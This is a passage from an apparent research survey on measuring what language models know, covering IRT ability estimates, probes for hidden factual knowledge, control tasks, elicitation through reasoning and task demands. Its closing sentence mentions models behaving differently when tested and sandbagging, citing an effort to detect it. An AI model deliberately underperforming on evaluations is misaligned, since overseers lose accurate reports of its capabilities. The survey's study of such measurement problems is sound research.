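The team interprets θ₁ as the ability to check which actions are possible and what they change, and θ₂ as the ability to work out which situations can ever be reached. Larger models score much higher on θ₁ but barely higher on θ₂. If ability were measured on a single scale, a task that depends on θ₂ would therefore seem to get harder relative to other tasks as models grow.

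Huang and colleagues then trained probes on two Qwen models to predict both difficulties, b₁ and b₂, for questions from a task the probe had never seen. For the larger, 27-billion-parameter model, the probes' average squared error was 2.72, compared with 3.81 for a prediction from surface features such as the number of possible actions. A baseline that used only the task each question came from had an error of 4.00, but the task label provides no useful information when the task is unseen.

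When the team removed from the activations whatever those surface features could predict, the error rose to 3.60, and most of the larger model's advantage disappeared. The team also chose the layer with the lowest error on the same held-out tasks, which makes the probe look more accurate than it is. Since difficulty varies mostly between tasks and there are only eight tasks, the probe results are weak evidence for two separate difficulties inside the model. The behavioural evidence is stronger, because giving the 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of the facts that could become true raised its estimated θ₂ without detectably changing its θ₁.

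## Factual knowledge that answers do not show

The probes in the last section predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Probes can also score individual answers, and some score the correct answer highest on questions that the model gets wrong. If such cases reflect knowledge in the model, its test scores understate that knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often such cases occur with simple facts in *Inside-Out*.

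### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K depends on which score researchers use. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its activations. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score and the difference is statistically significant.

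One of the questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three scores for each of Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when a prompt proposes the answer and asks whether it is right. The third comes from a probe.

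| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability puts "Volvo" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" below all four, so K is 3/8. P(True) gets five pairs right, and one of the three it misses is a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe gets all eight right. It gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct, but K depends only on the order of the scores.

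### A thousand answers to each question

The team tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. A larger model from another family then judged which answers were correct, and its judgments were over 99% accurate when checked against human labels.

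The probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations after the model has processed a question and an answer. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher average K than P(True), which was always the best external score. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, making up 7.2% of all questions, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect answer. Luck can't explain these rankings, because the questions about spouses drew more than 200 different answers each on average, and a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

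The team also used the scores to choose one answer per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's normal answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Probe's favourite of 1,000 samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Probe's favourite, with missing correct answers added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

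Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains least from the probe. This is possible because K gives every pair equal weight. If a question has one correct and 200 incorrect answers, moving the correct answer from 101st place to 11th raises K from 0.50 to 0.95, but the top-ranked answer is still wrong. A large gap in K can therefore reflect partial rather than full knowledge of many facts.

### Could the probe supply the knowledge?

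The main objection to such results is that researchers train the probe on labelled examples, so it may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model has no knowledge of these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define

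selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The neural network could have learned almost any labelling, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

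Gekhman and colleagues report no control task, but they took other precautions. Their probe is linear, and they trained it on 2,000 questions that don't appear in the test. Where questions and answers both name people, they also removed training questions about anyone who is an answer in the test. The probe worked nearly as well with half as much training data. Because it has a few thousand weights and was trained on other facts, it can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58.

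It could still have learned general cues to correctness, such as how often an answer is correct, since the same record label or manufacturer can be the answer to many questions. That frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared for questions about spouses, where answers rarely repeat.

The probe may also rely on the form of the answer. In training, every correct example matched the wording of the reference answer, whereas the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more unusual text. In the test, the correct answers that the team added by hand also had the reference wording. A probe that gives higher scores to well-formed, official names would therefore do better on these added answers, which the model never generated. It might score "Volvo Buses" above "Volvo" for the same reason.

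A control task for facts could give each answer a fixed random label, so that "BMW", for example, counts as "correct" whatever the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly adapts control tasks to current models, using random labels that depend only on a state's position in the model's written reasoning. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike natural language because its best solution is pure memorisation. Random labels would also not reveal whether a probe relies on the form of names. Adding correct answers from other questions as decoys would be a better test, because they have the same form but are wrong for the question being asked.

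The training data has another weakness, though one that would tend to hide knowledge. The team trained the probe on questions that the model answers correctly, so that it would learn to tell answers apart and not just recognise familiar questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses evidence that such training can't separate "correct" from "what the model will say". A probe that had learned to predict what the model will say would have favoured "BMW".

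### Later tests and disputes

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 500 factual questions. They checked whether the first token of the correct answer could be distinguished in the middle layers from up to eight decoys, which were answers to similar questions. One of their three methods was a trained probe, which they compared with a probe trained on random labels. Another was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier activations and so needs no training that could add knowledge the model lacks. With all three methods, the correct token stood out in a substantial share of the cases where the model's output favoured a different token.

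The researchers also pushed the final activations towards the correct token, which made it the top-ranked token in most failures for most models. This is weak evidence of knowledge because the researchers supplied the answer. Most full answers also remained wrong. In a more informative experiment, they found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another, and copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. This increased support for the correct answer, so some failures depend on the prompt rather than on missing knowledge.

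Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is present in the output. They had Qwen3 models judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems and was right on half. Yet the difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81%. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing.

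A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question, and raising every answer's raw score equally doesn't change their order. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple mazes, not factual recall.

Their controls are more of a challenge to the factual study. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe that judged conclusions without the premises still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. The factual study has neither control, and both seem especially important because *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that signals of truthfulness tend to come from the answer alone when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues could check for this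 by showing the model the answers without the question.

A probe might also read information that any language model would have. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of other models. The work on probes that predict success lacks this comparison. A model's own activations had no consistent advantage overall, since the models agreed on most questions. Where they disagreed, its own activations were about 5% better on factual questions but no better on mathematics. Some of the signal therefore reflects what a particular model remembers, although these probes used activations from the question alone, without a proposed answer.

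### Bringing the answers out

If models know facts that they fail to state, they should state some of them under better conditions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this from behaviour alone, with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. They count it as known if the model also answers four questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject.

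GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall about a quarter to a third when they don't reason first. Reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that models encode but don't otherwise know. The team, which includes Gekhman, suggests that models may be able to recall apparently hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. The results of *Inside-Out* are compatible with this because it used only one wording per question.

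Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from their definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on every task, 99% of facts would count as encoded and 66% as known. The gains from reasoning are harder to explain this way.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found similar gains on the four question types from the original study. With reasoning, the models answered more questions correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 46% of these questions correctly on a single attempt. It answered 55% correctly when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think" repeated many times, though real reasoning helped more. The repeated words contain no facts,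 so the model must already have stored the facts it needed for the additional answers.

None of these experiments tests whether the probe detects knowledge. A direct test would have the same models reason before answering the questions on which all 1,000 samples were wrong. If the probe does detect knowledge, the answers it ranked first should appear more often than the ones it ranked low.

### Performance and competence

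Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it. Developmental psychologists face a related problem when a child fails a test because of what they call task demands, such as confusing instructions or too much to remember.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests the same abilities with higher and lower task demands in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the model must either say which of two sentences is more grammatical or, in the less demanding version, assign the grammatical one a higher probability. For analogies and trick questions, it must either write the answer or just assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. For word prediction, it must predict the last word of a passage, with or without an explicit question about it.

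Models generally did better when tasks were less demanding, and the difference shrank as models grew. This trend was significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction but not for trick questions. The difference also shrank as one model was trained, for both abilities tested.

Guessing could contribute to the analogy result, because a model that knows nothing can pick the right option by luck but will rarely write the right answer. It can't explain the grammar and word prediction results, because both versions of those tasks are equally easy to get right by luck.

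Such demands distort comparisons between models. Suppose a small model gets 50% of questions right when it writes the answers and 80% when it chooses between options, while a large model gets 80% and 90%. If the questions are equally difficult, a Rasch model puts the two models' abilities 1.39 logits apart on the written test and 0.81 apart on the multiple-choice test. A factor analysis of written tests could therefore find a factor that partly reflects how well models handle the format.

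When the aim is to measure stored knowledge, producing an answer is merely a task demand, and ranking proposed answers is a purer test. But producing answers is part of the ability to answer questions, so a model that can only recognise them lacks an important part of that ability. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models learn to verify facts before they can produce them, and that after a fact changes, a model may accept both the old and the new answer. Accepting a correct answer is therefore not enough for knowledge, which is a good reason to define K by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones.

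### What a latent estimate should track

An IRT ability fitted to a model's ordinary answers estimates how well the model answers under ordinary conditions. That estimate can still be right when the model has hidden knowledge, but it is then a poor measure of what the model has stored. The ordinary estimate is the right one for a company choosing a model to answer customers' questions. Someone worried that a model might reveal dangerous information needs to know what it can do with better prompts, more attempts or further training.

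A probe ranks answers that someone has already proposed, and it may detect information that no prompt can bring out. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to choose among the models' own samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples. A high internal score is therefore a reason to try harder to elicit an ability, but it does not measure how much effort would be needed.

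Estimates of what a model can be brought to do also depend on how success is counted. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes latent capability, which requires a correct answer to at least one of several variations of a question, from reliable capability, which requires correct answers to all of them. A model can meet the first standard by luck. If it has a 5% chance of guessing each variation correctly, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one of ten right.

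Researchers could estimate a model's knowledge separately from how well it copes with the format by testing it under several conditions and including the demands of each condition in the statistical model, as a measurement layout does. This works only if the model tries equally hard in every condition. Scores also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested, as in the sandbagging that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect.
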